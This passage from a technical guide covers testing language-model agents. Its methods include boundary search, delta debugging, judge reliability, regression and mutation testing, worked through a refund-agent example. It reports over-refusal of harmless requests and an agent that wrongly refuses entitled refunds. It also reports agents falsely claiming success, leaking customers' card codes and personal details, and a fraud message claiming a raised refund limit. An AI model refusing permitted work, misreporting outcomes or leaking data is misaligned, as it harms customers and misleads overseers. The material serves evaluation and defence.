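A jump half as large therefore takes about four times as many runs to detect, and two jumps half as far apart take about twice as many. Once the algorithm has isolated a jump, only the jump's size matters. Graf and Thuot assume that behaviour is constant between jumps, and they tested the algorithm on artificial data, so the formula is only a rough guide for an agent.

Adaptive random testing is an alternative that spreads tests evenly over the input space without a fixed grid. Lin and colleagues mention that researchers have recently adapted it to applications built on language models.

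### Requests without a natural order

Two requests may differ in tone and wording rather than in an amount, so there is no obvious midpoint. The tester can create one by listing the differences and changing half of them. Suppose the agent refuses one request for $174 and approves another that differs in four ways:

| Request | Friendly tone | Amount in words | Gift receipt | Spelling mistake | Agent's usual action |
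|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | no | no | refuses |
| First test | yes | yes | no | no | refuses |
| Second test | yes | yes | yes | no | approves |
| Other request | yes | yes | yes | yes | approves |

Two tests are enough to find a boundary pair, meaning two neighbouring inputs that the agent treats differently. The requests in this pair differ only in whether the customer mentions a gift receipt. If the two starting requests had eight differences, finding a boundary pair would take three tests.

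The gift receipt may not be the whole cause, because the agent may approve only if the customer mentions a receipt *and* is friendly. If she had changed the tone last, she would have concluded that the tone was the cause. She can check by starting from the second test and undoing one change at a time. If the agent refuses without the friendly tone but still approves when the amount is in digits, then the tone matters and writing the amount in words doesn't.

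Delta debugging automates this kind of reduction. A program removes parts of an input that causes a failure, keeps any smaller version that still fails, and stops when removing any remaining part would make the failure disappear. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out why chat models refuse harmless requests. In one example, a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) in the background. The method traced the refusal to the word "kill". The model answered when the researchers changed that word to "terminate", so the two versions of the question are a boundary pair.

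When Zhou and colleagues tested six models, rewriting only the phrases that delta debugging had found reduced refusals of harmless requests by an average of 69%, so those phrases were often responsible for the refusals. Rewriting the whole request worked better on one of the two collections of requests, which suggests that the rest of the wording sometimes matters too.

Delta debugging usually relies on an assumption like the one behind bisection. *SkillReducer* (2026) describes it as requiring a monotone condition, meaning that if a set of parts produces the effect, adding more parts never cancels it. A language model can easily violate this condition, since it might refuse a question about killing a process but answer it once the user adds that the computer is their own. Delta debugging then gives one possible explanation for the failure, and removing the parts in a different order could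 give another.

### From one boundary to many

The methods so far begin with two inputs that produce different behaviour. *Automated black-box boundary value detection* (2023) introduced AutoBVA, which finds both inputs itself and needs only a program it can run. It picks a starting input and a direction, such as lowering the day in a date. It takes steps that double in size until the output changes, then bisects to find exactly where the change occurs. Starting from 13 February 2022, it tries the 12th, the 10th, the 6th and then day −2, which causes an error. Repeatedly halving the gap leads to the 1st, which is valid, and day 0, which isn't.

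If the refund tester knew only that the agent approves $110, she could test higher amounts, doubling the step each time. She would try $111, $113, $117, $125, $141 and $173, get a refusal at $173, and need five more tests to find that the boundary lies between $141 and $142. But the steps soon become large enough to skip a narrow range of amounts that the agent treats differently.

AutoBVA then scores each pair by how much the output changes for a given change in input, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. The score may be zero everywhere except at a boundary, so it can't guide the search towards one, and the choice of starting points matters a great deal. Drawing whole numbers uniformly at random worked badly, and the researchers suspect this is because it favours very large ones. They did better by first choosing at random how many binary digits a number should have, so that small numbers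 came up about as often as large ones.

AutoBVA was tried on four selected programs and 654 others from a wide sample. One boundary it found showed that the documentation for the programming language Julia did not match the language's behaviour. In a popular function that converts byte counts into readable text, it found an input of about 10²¹ that produced "1000.0 EB", while one more byte caused an error.

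Keeping the highest-scoring pairs can leave much of a boundary unexplored. Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2025), in *SETBVE*, addressed this with a grid like that of MAP-Elites, in which each cell holds the sharpest boundary pair of a particular kind. Their tool has three parts:

1. The Sampler generates random pairs of inputs and puts them in the grid.
2. The Explorer changes stored pairs to fill empty cells or find sharper examples.
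3. The Tracer searches around the best pairs to follow each boundary further.

On ten functions that take whole numbers, SETBVE filled between 37 and 82 percentage points more of the grid than AutoBVA. AutoBVA typically stopped improving after 30 seconds, while SETBVE was still finding new kinds of pair in ten-minute runs. The comparison favours SETBVE because it was designed to fill the grid and AutoBVA was not. AutoBVA's pairs were generally sharper.

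Akbarova (2026), in *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries*, extends the comparison to 30 functions. For example, on a function that classifies people by height and weight, AutoBVA found only a few pairs on the line between normal and overweight, while SETBVE followed the line across a wide range of heights. SETBVE found more of each boundary but did not find any new ones.

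Tracing would help the refund tester if the agent's limit depended on when the customer bought the item. Once she has found the boundary between $141 and $142 for purchases made 10 days ago, she can try the same two amounts for purchases made 20 days ago. If the agent still treats them differently, she has located the boundary for 20-day-old purchases with two tests instead of six. If it doesn't, she can search nearby amounts.

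SETBVE still needs someone to define a small change for each type of input, which is easy for numbers and hard for text. Akbarova's later tool, ABEX, uses language models for this instead. One model reviews the search results so far and chooses whether to keep the current strategy, return to an earlier one or switch to a new one. Others write the new strategy as step-by-step instructions, and another follows them to produce pairs of inputs. ABEX then runs the function on these pairs, so a poor strategy wastes a few attempts but can't create a false boundary.

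Akbarova evaluated ABEX on 20 functions, including ones that check email addresses and rate passwords. For most of the numeric functions, ABEX found sharper boundaries than either a conventional search or a language model given a single prompt. It also found meaningful boundaries in functions that take text, lists or a mixture of types. Each search used millions of tokens and cost a few dollars.

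These studies don't measure how many faults the tools find, and nobody has a complete list of the boundaries in these functions to compare the results with. All three tools work on small functions that return almost instantly. An agent is slower and less predictable, so a tester would have to run each pair many times and could try far fewer pairs.

### Searching for uncertain outcomes

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation searches for requests that a language model handles correctly about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) developed it in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* to compare models, because a test that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them. They used it to test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, follow instructions with constraints, and stick to a correct answer when the user disagrees.

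The search builds each test from a plain request and a few "skills", which are additions that make it harder, such as a role-play scenario or a limit on length. Even with only 52 skills, there are about 22,000 ways to choose three of them, and each combination can go with hundreds of requests. The search therefore works like this:

1. Choose a plain request by Thompson sampling. Like AdaT², the program keeps a range of plausible rewards for each option, but it draws one value at random from each range and picks the highest draw, instead of comparing the tops of the ranges.
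2. Choose how many skills to add. If recent tests were too easy, the program tends to add more, and if they were too hard, fewer.
3. Choose compatible skills, again by Thompson sampling.
4. Combine the request and the skills into one message, with a language model or a fixed template.
5. Run the message several times, estimate the pass rate p, and calculate the reward.
6. Use the reward to update the ranges, then start again.

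The reward is:

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

It is 1 when the model passes half the time, and falls to 0 when it always passes or always fails. But an uncertain outcome is different from a jump. The table applies the formula to three versions of the refund agent. (It makes no difference whether p counts approvals or refusals.)

| Agent's behaviour | Approval rate at $141 and $142 | Reward at $141 and $142 | Change between them |
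|---|---|---|---|
| single sharp drop | 90% and 5% | 0.20 and 0.10 | 85 points |
| steady decline | 49% and 48% | 0.98 and 0.96 | 1 point |
| approves half of all requests, whatever the amount | 50% and 50% | 1 and 1 | none |

The sharp drop receives the lowest rewards, so a search that followed this formula would tend to move away from it. A tester who wants to find jumps could instead reward the difference between the approval rates of two neighbouring requests, although this would require runs at both. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation is still useful for finding requests whose outcome depends largely on chance, and that randomness is itself a problem when money is at stake. The tester can then try the neighbours of those requests to see whether the outcome becomes consistent abruptly or gradually.

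Wang and colleagues tested the search on nine open-weight chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and category, it looked for about 50 uncertain tests, which the model would pass about half the time. The researchers then ran every test 40 times on all nine models to estimate the test's difficulty. Based on these estimates, the intended model's predicted average pass rate was between 40% and 60% in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category. The worst miss was a predicted rate of 83% for one model on its harmful-request tests. The search therefore usually found uncertain tests, but only among the requests and skills on its lists.

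### Predicting untested requests

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses past test results to predict the result of any other test and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar inputs have similar results, and a formula called a kernel specifies how quickly that similarity fades as inputs get further apart. Predictions are more certain near inputs the tester has already tried, which helps her choose what to test next.

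Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use this approach to estimate how well a generative AI model performs and to find inputs on which it fails. To judge similarity, ProEval can use the results of other models on the same questions, since questions that several models fail together probably have something in common. If there are no such results, it compares the meanings of the texts with embeddings. It treats an input x as a possible failure if:

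μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ

Here μ(x) is the predicted severity of the failure, σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction, λ is the severity that counts as a failure, and β is the weight given to uncertainty. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, an input with a predicted severity of 0.4 is worth testing if the uncertainty is 0.2 but not if it is 0.05.

On benchmarks of reasoning, safety and classification, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate average performance to within one percentage point. It also found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate tests with language models.

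A Gaussian process isn't a good way to locate a jump. Suppose the refund tester finds that the agent approves 90% of requests for $134 and 5% of requests for $150, and her Gaussian process starts from an average of 47.5%. It will predict 47.5% at $142, midway between the two tests, and a similar figure at $141. The agent actually approves 90% at $141 and 5% at $142. More tests would make the predicted slope steeper without turning it into a jump. Embeddings make this worse, because requests for $141 and $142 have almost the same meaning. Smoothing out the jump does less harm to an estimate of average performance, since predictions that are too low on one side can offset those that are too high on the other.

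*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes this problem in engineering simulations, where a small change in conditions can make a system behave quite differently. Gaussian process methods often look for inputs where the prediction equals a threshold, but at a jump there may be no such input. For example, the refund agent's approval rate drops from 90% to 5%, and there is no amount at which it is 50%.

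They solve this by predicting only which side of the boundary an input is on. They label each tested input and fit a separating line or surface with a support vector machine, a standard method for dividing data into two classes. They then spread new tests along the estimated boundary to avoid repeatedly testing the same part. In their examples, this often located boundaries with fewer simulations than existing methods needed.

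A tester could use the same method to draw a boundary for the refund agent on a chart of amounts and days since purchase. But Betti and colleagues assume that the same input always gives the same result, and leave randomness to future work. The tester would therefore have to label each point with the majority result of several runs. This can make a gradual change look sharp, so she would still need to compare approval rates just on either side of the boundary.

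### Choosing a method

Few of these methods have any results on agents. *SkillReducer* uses delta debugging to look for the shortest description that still leads an agent to choose the right set of stored instructions, but this shortens one component of the agent rather than a customer's request. Song and Cai's finer scans of their puzzle agent come closest to locating a boundary in an agent's behaviour, but they varied only how much the agent had to track. Lin and colleagues aimed tests at the boundaries of customer-service agents but did not narrow the gap between two inputs. Bisection is a sensible place for a tester with a real agent to start, because it is simple and she can check its answer directly.

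| Method | What it needs | When to choose it | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection with repeated runs | an ordered quantity and two values with different behaviour | for a limit on money, time or number of items | simulated coins |
| Coarse grid, then bisection | an ordered quantity and enough runs for the grid | when there may be several boundaries | artificial data; scans of a puzzle agent |
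| Changing half the differences, or delta debugging | two requests with different outcomes, or one failure that she can reduce | when wording or a combination of facts may be the cause | chat models; an agent's skill descriptions |
| Doubling steps, then bisection (AutoBVA) | one starting input and a direction | when she knows only one behaviour | ordinary functions |
| Tracing from known pairs (SETBVE) | a definition of a small change and many cheap runs | to see how a boundary moves as other facts change | ordinary functions |
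| Strategies from a language model (ABEX) | a budget for millions of tokens | for text or mixed inputs with no obvious small change | ordinary functions |
| Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | lists of requests and skills, and repeated runs | to find requests with uncertain outcomes | chat models |
| Gaussian process (ProEval) | a useful measure of similarity, ideally with earlier results | to estimate average performance or find likely failures | model benchmarks |
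| Classifier along the boundary | numerical inputs and reliable labels | to map a sharp boundary across several quantities | simulations without randomness |

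## Confirming that a reported failure is real

Suppose an overnight search of the refund agent reports 60 failures. Each report means only that a judge marked a run as failed. Before the tester asks the shop to change anything, she needs to find out which of the 60 show the agent doing something wrong. The table lists six checks in the order she should make them, each with an imaginary report that fails it.

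| Check | A report that fails it |
|---|---|
| The test's assumptions hold in the system | The test treats an order as two weeks old, but the database dates it to last year, so the agent was right to refuse a refund. |
| The conversation reached the intended state | The test is about consent, but the agent couldn't find the account and never proposed a refund. |
| The policy defines the expected behaviour | The agent refunded a $95 jacket and $9 postage, and the policy doesn't mention postage. |
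| The judge read the trace correctly | The agent wrote "I can approve up to $100, so I can't refund $174", and the judge recorded an approval. |
| The failure recurs | The agent returned an empty reply during an outage at the model's supplier, and answered properly in 40 reruns. |
| A real user could produce the input | The customer's message contains an internal code that only the shop's staff can see. |

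Checking that the test is sound before repeating a run saves work, because a flawed test fails every time.

### Whether the test was sound

Language models write many of these tests and sometimes invent facts in them. In the AgentEval study, a separate model, the auditor, checked the tests and verdicts with full access to the agent's code, policy and database. Lin and colleagues report that the auditor rejected boundary tests for the bank that relied on records or account states the database didn't contain. If a test has a customer close a card she doesn't own, the agent can only reply that it can't find the card, and a careless judge might call that a failure. A tester with only a chat window can first ask the agent to look up the record in a separate session.

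A sound test can still end before it reaches the behaviour it was meant to check. The agent may ask so many questions that the conversation runs out of turns, or a tool may crash. In the AgentEval study, the average share of boundary runs that were inconclusive ranged from 5% for the shop to 12% for the bank. The judge should mark such runs as inconclusive, but if it returns "fail" instead, only someone who reads the trace up to the decisive turn will notice the error.

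### What the agent had seen when it failed

In fault injection, testers deliberately make a tool return false information to find out how an agent copes. Suppose an airline customer asks to change her flight, and the tool returns "success" without changing the booking. The agent tells her that the flight has been changed. A tester might report that the agent ignored the true state of the booking, but that is fair only if the agent had looked at the booking again before it replied.

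He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, measured how often this condition holds. They ran five models on airline and shop tasks, with a planted fault in each of 1,191 runs. For every case they first established that an agent could have found the contradicting evidence in time. They then examined 141 runs with the false "success" message, and in 101 of them the agent treated the change as made:

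| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs |
|---|---|
| before it first relied on the change | 17 |
| only afterwards | 27 |
| never | 57 |

All 101 runs show that false information spread from the tool to the agent's later actions or replies. Only 17 support the stronger claim that the agent relied on it despite contrary evidence. This distinction also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false message in all 30 of its runs but never saw the unchanged booking. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the message once. These results show that GPT-5.6 Luna checks its work and DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't, but not how DeepSeek-V4-Pro would respond to contrary evidence.

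Rerunning a test doesn't guarantee that the agent will see the same information. In 11 of the 89 combinations of model and case that He and colleagues repeated, the repetitions differed in whether the agent saw the evidence before relying on the false information, only afterwards, or not at all. Two runs of nearly identical requests could therefore end differently because the agent happened to reread a record in only one of them. A tester who suspects a boundary should note what the agent saw in each run before attributing the different outcome to the wording.

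### Two measures of a valid test

A policy might not define what the agent should do, and Lin and colleagues treat this differently in their two studies. On AgentEval's own benchmark, 89% to 98% of its boundary tests count as valid. On the later benchmark, built for AdaT², only 47.7% to 68.1% of AgentEval's tests count as valid boundary tests with explicitly defined behaviour.

| Agent | Valid in AgentEval's benchmark | Valid in AdaT²'s benchmark | Valid and explicitly defined | Valid only through general knowledge |
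|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 98% | 82.2% | 55.6% | 26.7% |
| Bank | 89% | 90.1% | 68.1% | 22.0% |
| Shop | 95% | 90.4% | 66.3% | 24.1% |
| Telephone company | 96% | 83.7% | 47.7% | 36.0% |

Most of the gap comes from the different definitions. AgentEval's auditor requires a test's criteria to be consistent with the policy, and criteria can meet that requirement even if the policy doesn't cover the behaviour being tested. Lin and colleagues apply the explicit label only when the agent's own documents or code define every expected behaviour.

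The tests and the auditor also changed between the studies. The AdaT² paper rebuilt AgentEval with a different model writing the tests and no limit on their number. These changes may explain why the airline figure falls from 98% to 82% before the stricter requirement applies. On a sample of 60 airline tests, the AdaT² auditor agreed with a human expert on about 85% of the labels, while two other models given the same instructions agreed on 65% and 67%. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing test suites within a study than as absolute measures of quality.

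### Expectations that no document states

General knowledge is the only basis for the expected behaviour in 22.0% to 36.0% of AgentEval's tests, compared with 3.0% to 11.7% of AdaT²'s. Most of these expected behaviours are conversational habits, such as asking for a missing value.

Some unwritten expectations are legitimate, since no policy can list everything. In one AgentEval run, a customer gave the wrong details while activating a replacement debit card, and the bank's agent read out the stored expiry date, security code and last four digits. The bank should count that as a failure even without a written rule against it. Other expectations are arbitrary requirements added by the model that wrote the test, such as insisting that the agent ask which of three reservations a customer means instead of showing her all of them.

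In the AdaT² study, tests of this kind made up just under a third of AgentEval's valid tests but produced four of its eight false alarms. Eight false alarms are too few to establish that these tests are more prone to them. A tester could keep such reports on a separate list and ask the shop what it wants. If the shop agrees with the expectation, it can write the rule into the policy, which makes the test explicit. But if the harm is obvious, the tester should report the failure immediately.

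Discarding tests that rely on general knowledge would be a mistake, because it would hide harmful behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. In the AdaT² study, an expert reviewed the runs that the auditor had accepted as failures, and confirmed all 12 from AdaT²'s tests but only 6 of 13 from AgentEval's. The expert counted a failure only if the agent's own documents or code required different behaviour, so a test that relied on general knowledge could not produce a confirmed failure. That rule may account for part of AgentEval's worse result. The expert was also one of the researchers and knew which tool had produced each test.

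### How often automatic verdicts were wrong

The judge's false-alarm rate, the share of correct runs it marks as failures, was only 0.03 to 0.07 on AgentEval's boundary tests, depending on the agent. But when the researchers checked traces and tool calls against the policy by hand, they confirmed only 43 of the 81 boundary failures that the auditor had accepted as real, and 43 of the 69 functional failures.

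The published rates make it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened to the 945 or so valid boundary tests:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Judge reported a failure, auditor accepted it, a person confirmed it | 43 |
| Judge reported a failure, auditor accepted it, a person did not confirm it | 38 |
| Judge reported a failure, auditor called it a false alarm | about 35 |
| Judge passed the run, and the auditor agreed | about 755 |
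| Inconclusive, or a failure that the judge missed | about 75 |

The judge reported about 116 failures, of which 43 (37%) were confirmed. The false-alarm rate is only 4.4% (35 out of 790), but the auditor decided what counted as a false alarm, so this figure leaves out 38 reports that it had wrongly accepted. Even if all 38 were false alarms, the rate would be just 9%. Correct runs outnumbered confirmed failures by about 19 to 1, so even a 9% rate would produce more false alarms than there were confirmed failures. If the agents had failed ten times as often and the rate had stayed at 9%, more than nine in ten reports would have been right.

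*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store memories between tasks, found the same pattern. On one set of 252 artificial office cases, a judge missed no violations, but 42 of its roughly 59 reports were wrong.

A high overall rate of agreement with an expert can also hide this problem. The AdaT² auditor agreed with the expert on an estimated 99.4% of airline runs, but nearly all of those were passes. Of the seven runs the judge had marked as failures, the auditor and the expert disagreed on two. The two other models tested as auditors made the same two mistakes, so checking with either of them would not have caught the errors.

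A judge's consistency also doesn't show that it is right. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the same judge assessed each of 774 runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, but a judge that misunderstood a rule in the same way every time would match it 100% of the time.

Judges can also detect that something is wrong without establishing that the agent was at fault. In SSCBench, one language model judge received a description of the planted fault and had to decide whether the agent had relied on it. It answered yes for 16 of 20 runs in which the agent had not. A program that looked for violations of patterns in the database wrongly flagged 29 of 32 such runs, although it flagged none of the 40 runs without a planted fault. By contrast, three people reviewing the runs separately agreed on the step at which the agent first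 relied on the false information in 84 of 86 runs.

But a tester shouldn't assume that every disputed report is wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims for systems that answer questions from documents, and reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. None was a genuine false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found a real error other than the planted one.

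Judges miss failures as well. When Lin and colleagues edited correct conversations to contain a wrong value or a skipped check, AgentEval's judge caught an average of 74 out of 89. Failures are harder to catch when the agent's replies look fine. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in 44% to 52% of failures on customer-service tasks where only the agent could change the system, the agent claimed success but the system's state showed otherwise. *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends using a judge's measured miss rate to correct an agent's reported quality, instead of just reporting both figures. A tester who can read the database should use it to determine whether the agent paid a refund.

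### How a search can exploit a weak judge

A guided search multiplies a judge's mistakes. Suppose the refund judge wrongly classifies "I can approve up to $100" as an approval, and the agent uses that phrase in 2% of its replies. In 900 random tests, this would produce about 18 false reports. A guided search would then generate variations of those 18 requests because they appeared to cause failures. If it ran 300 variations and the agent used the phrase in half of them, it would add another 150 false reports.

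The search may even turn up the judge's mistakes more readily than the agent's, because a judge that misreads the same sentence every time gives it a stronger signal than an agent that wrongly pays a refund in 30% of runs.

Leonard Tang argues that a judge has to be credible before anyone optimises against it. In his talk, he warns that judges give fabricated reasons for their verdicts, apply clear instructions inconsistently and give different verdicts when the answers are reordered. He recommends using more computing power on each verdict, for example by having several models criticise one another's assessments. He claims that a small model, GPT-4o mini, beat the larger o1 when arranged this way, but AI Engineer points out that his company's paper ranks that arrangement below o1. The tester should therefore test any such judge on her own agent's traces.

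A simple precaution is for the tester to pause the search after its first 20 reports and read them. If several contain the same misreading, she can correct the judge before the search uses up its budget. She can also confirm failures with something other than the judge that guided the search, such as the shop's payment records.

### Repeating the run

Once the tester trusts the test and the verdict, she reruns the test to measure how often the agent fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a second execution may return different model outputs, clock readings and results from outside services. She needs fresh runs because a playback that keeps the recorded replies can show whether a corrected judge reaches the right verdict, but not whether the agent would make the same mistake again.

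A tester who reruns a failed case to estimate its failure rate should leave out the original run, because she selected it for having failed. If the agent fails in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will all pass, so passing reruns don't prove that the reported failure wasn't real. If the payment records show that the agent refunded $174 against policy, the failure was real even if it never happens again.

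### Whether a customer could send it

AI Engineer's account of Tang's talk separates plausible variations on ordinary requests from deliberate attacks. A misspelt refund request is a plausible variation, while a message claiming that the shop has raised its limit to $500 is probably an attack. Both can reveal real failures, but the shop may want to handle them differently. It can use past messages to estimate how many customers the misspelling affects, whereas one successful fraudster might repeat the same attack many times.

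The tester should reject only inputs that nobody could produce. In one AgentEval test, a customer asked a shop's agent for someone else's order and insisted it was hers. The agent refused, but revealed the owner's user ID, city, state and ZIP code. Honest customers would rarely make that request, but anyone with a stranger's order number could.

### Reducing a failing conversation

A failing conversation often contains messages that have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging can reduce a single request to the words that trigger the failure, and it also works on a sequence of actions. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, an early paper on the method, describes applying it to user actions as well as to the Mozilla web browser's input.

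Suppose the refund agent pays $174 in 90% of runs of a conversation with eight messages from the customer:

1. a greeting
2. the order number
3. a complaint about the delivery
4. a request for $174
5. a mention of a gift receipt
6. a question about opening hours
7. a thank-you
8. "yes, go ahead"

The tester tries removing large pieces first and then smaller ones.

| What she tries removing | Result | Messages left |
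|---|---|---|
| each half in turn | the agent no longer pays | 8 |
| each pair in turn (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) | the agent no longer pays | 8 |
| each message in turn | the agent still pays without 1, 3, 6 and 7 | 4 |
| 2, 4 and 5 again, now that the others have gone | the agent no longer pays | 4 |

The shortened conversation contains the order number, the request, the gift receipt and the consent. The process takes 17 trials, or 85 runs if she repeats each trial five times.

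She needs the repeats because an unlucky run could make her discard the wrong message. She might accept a shorter version only if the agent pays in at least three of five runs. A version that fails 90% of the time would meet this rule 99% of the time, and one that fails 5% of the time would meet it about once in 900 attempts. But if the original conversation fails in 30% of runs, an equally good shorter version would meet the rule 16% of the time. She would then need more runs and a lower threshold.

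She also has to check that the short version fails in the same way. *SEDCoT* (2026), a paper on translating old computer programs, gives the example of a program that crashes on "abc" and, because of a separate line of code, on "ab". A method that checks only for a crash will shorten "abc" to "ab", and a programmer who then repairs "ab" may leave "abc" broken. *Simplifying Contract-Violating Traces* (2012) accepts a shorter sequence only if it leads to the same bad state, and replays it several times when the system is unpredictable. For the refund agent, a shorter version should count as failing only if the agent still pays $174.

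Removing context can also change what the agent *ought* to do. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asked for a misleading email to use in security training, and delta debugging isolated the fragment "create misleading and convincing hoaxes". A model might be right to refuse that fragment when it appears alone, so the tester should check the shortened conversation against the policy again.

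Reduction can greatly shorten long runs. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reran subsets of the steps in coding agents' failed runs to find a small set that still produced the same error, cutting the median run from 129 steps to 8. Their program can also remove or replace one step and replay the rest to test whether the failure depends on that step. This is more reliable than asking a language model to find the cause by reading the trace. When Wang and colleagues planted a faulty step, a model reading the traces named that step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time.

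## Retesting after changes and estimating what remains unfound

Suppose the shop's developer learns that the refund agent pays out up to $141 and adds a sentence to its prompt: "Never approve a refund above $100." The tester runs four stored requests 20 times on each version of the agent:

| Amount | Correct action | Approvals with the old prompt | Approvals with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
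| $100 | approve | 18 | 11 |
| $101 | refuse | 18 | 1 |
| $141 | refuse | 18 | 0 |
| $142 | refuse | 1 | 0 |

The new sentence has stopped nearly all of the wrong payments, but the agent now also refuses almost half of the customers who are entitled to $100. If the tester had stored only requests above the limit, she would have seen the improvement but missed these refusals. She needs requests from both sides of each boundary to tell whether the agent has been fixed or has just become stricter.

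### Why boundaries move

The refund agent switches from approving to refusing at a certain amount, and any change that makes it more or less likely to approve can move that amount. A new sentence in the prompt can do this even for requests the sentence doesn't mention. A new model may interpret the same prompt differently. A change to a tool can also move the boundary, even if the prompt and model stay the same. If the order tool used to return only an item's price and now includes $9 postage, an agent with a limit of exactly $100 will start to refuse a refund for a $95 jacket.

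The tester should therefore rerun the stored pairs after a change to any of the three, and also on a schedule, because a supplier may update its model without telling anyone. If the agent now treats both sides of a pair the same way, the boundary has moved or disappeared, and the tester can find out which by bisecting again over a wider range. The $141 request stays in the suite after the repair, since a later edit could bring the fault back. The expected results must change when the policy does. If the shop raises its limit to $150, the correct action at $101, $141 and $142 changes from refusing to approving, and the suite needs a new pair at $150 and $151.

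A tester can also reuse automatically generated tests. Lin and colleagues note that AgentEval has to explore an agent only once, and its tests can then run again whenever the code or the model changes. But most of these tests cover only one side of a boundary. When Lin and colleagues rebuilt AgentEval for their later study, its tests for the telephone company reached 64 boundaries defined in the agent's documents or code, but covered both sides of only one.

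### Deciding whether the agent has become worse

The fall from 18 approvals to 11 at $100 could be bad luck. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule for such cases, with three possible verdicts:

- **Fail** if the new version's pass rate is lower by a statistically significant amount and the drop is at least δ, a size that the tester chooses in advance.
- **Pass** if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a real drop of δ.
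- **Inconclusive** in all other cases.

Suppose she chooses δ = 10 percentage points, a significance level of 5% and a 90% chance of detection. The third column below gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a fall at least this large if the two versions were equally good.

| Approvals at $100, old and new | Drop | Probability by chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 11 of 20 | 35 points | 1.5% | fail |
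| 18 and 15 of 20 | 15 points | 20% | inconclusive |
| 270 and 264 of 300 | 2 points | 26% | pass |

The second row is inconclusive because 20 runs are too few to rule out a 10-point drop. Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. But the formula doesn't account for the rule's other condition for a fail verdict, which is an observed drop of at least 10 points. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time, so the chance of detection is only about 50%. The tester can restore the 90% chance by keeping the 215 runs and lowering the minimum observed drop to 5 points.

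A sequential test can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares the agent with a fixed target instead of with the old version. Suppose the target is a 90% pass rate and a tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. The test keeps a running score, adding 0.69 for each failure and subtracting 0.12 for each pass. The agent fails if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it reaches −2.25. An agent that starts with five failures in a row therefore fails, and one that starts with 20 passes in a row passes. An agent that passes 90% of the time would need about 54 runs on average.

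In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed about 22 runs where a fixed plan used 100. But all of those runs passed, so this is close to the best case. Bhardwaj also compared traces by a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how many steps it took, and reports that fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with 86% power while pass/fail testing had none. But nobody had planted a fault and the pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop for pass/fail testing to detect. The 86% measures sensitivity to any change in behaviour, harmful or not. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read a few traces but not to block a release.

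### What boundary coverage leaves out

AgentAssay also scores how thoroughly a set of tests exercises an agent. It measures the share of the agent's tools that the tests used, the share of tool sequences they covered out of an estimated total, the variety of states reached, the share of intended models tested, and boundary coverage. The overall score is the geometric mean of these five measures, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

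The boundaries in this measure are the extreme values that a tool accepts. A boundary counts as tested if the agent called the tool with a value at or near it in at least one run. If the payment tool accepts amounts from $0.01 to $5,000, a one-cent refund would count. The $100 refund would not, although it is at the edge of the shop's policy. Neither would the $101 request, because an agent that correctly refuses it never calls the tool. An agent that follows the policy cannot test the $5,000 boundary.

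High boundary coverage therefore shows that the tests tried the tool's extreme values, which helps find crashes, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent applies its policy. To assess that, the tester could list the policy's conditions and report the share she has tested with both cases that meet the condition and cases that don't.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A test suite may report no failures because the agent is good or because the suite is too weak to detect its faults. To find out, a tester can make mutant agents, which are copies of the agent with a fault planted in each, and run the suite on them. The share of mutants that the suite detects is its mutation score.

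Lin and colleagues did this for AgentEval. For a prompt fault, they changed one rule in the agent's policy, and for a tool fault, they made a tool return or store wrong data. These are the average numbers caught over five runs of each test:

| Agent | Prompt faults caught | Tool faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6.4 of 8 | 4.8 of 8 |
| Shop | 7.8 of 8 | 3.4 of 8 |
| Telephone company | 7.8 of 8 | 5.6 of 8 |
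| Bank | 6.0 of 8 | 3.2 of 5 |
| Total | 28.0 of 32 | 17.0 of 29 |

Lin and colleagues chose each fault to affect something an existing valid test checks, and made sure that it could show up in the conversation. The results therefore measure how often a test catches a fault it could detect, but not how many faults the suite could detect.

The tests missed the shop's tool faults for two reasons. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value from the rest of the conversation, so the judge passed it. At other times it noticed the tool's result was wrong and handed the customer to a human, as its policy requires, and the judge called the run inconclusive. The agent behaved well in both cases, but the tool was still broken and could mislead the agent in another conversation.

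Lin and colleagues ran a harder trial in the AdaT² study. They planted eight faults in the airline's agent and eight in the shop's, each by rewriting one passage of the policy. They defined the faults before running any tests on the faulty copies. A test counted as catching a fault only if it passed on the original agent and failed on the faulty one, and the auditor confirmed that the planted fault caused the failure.

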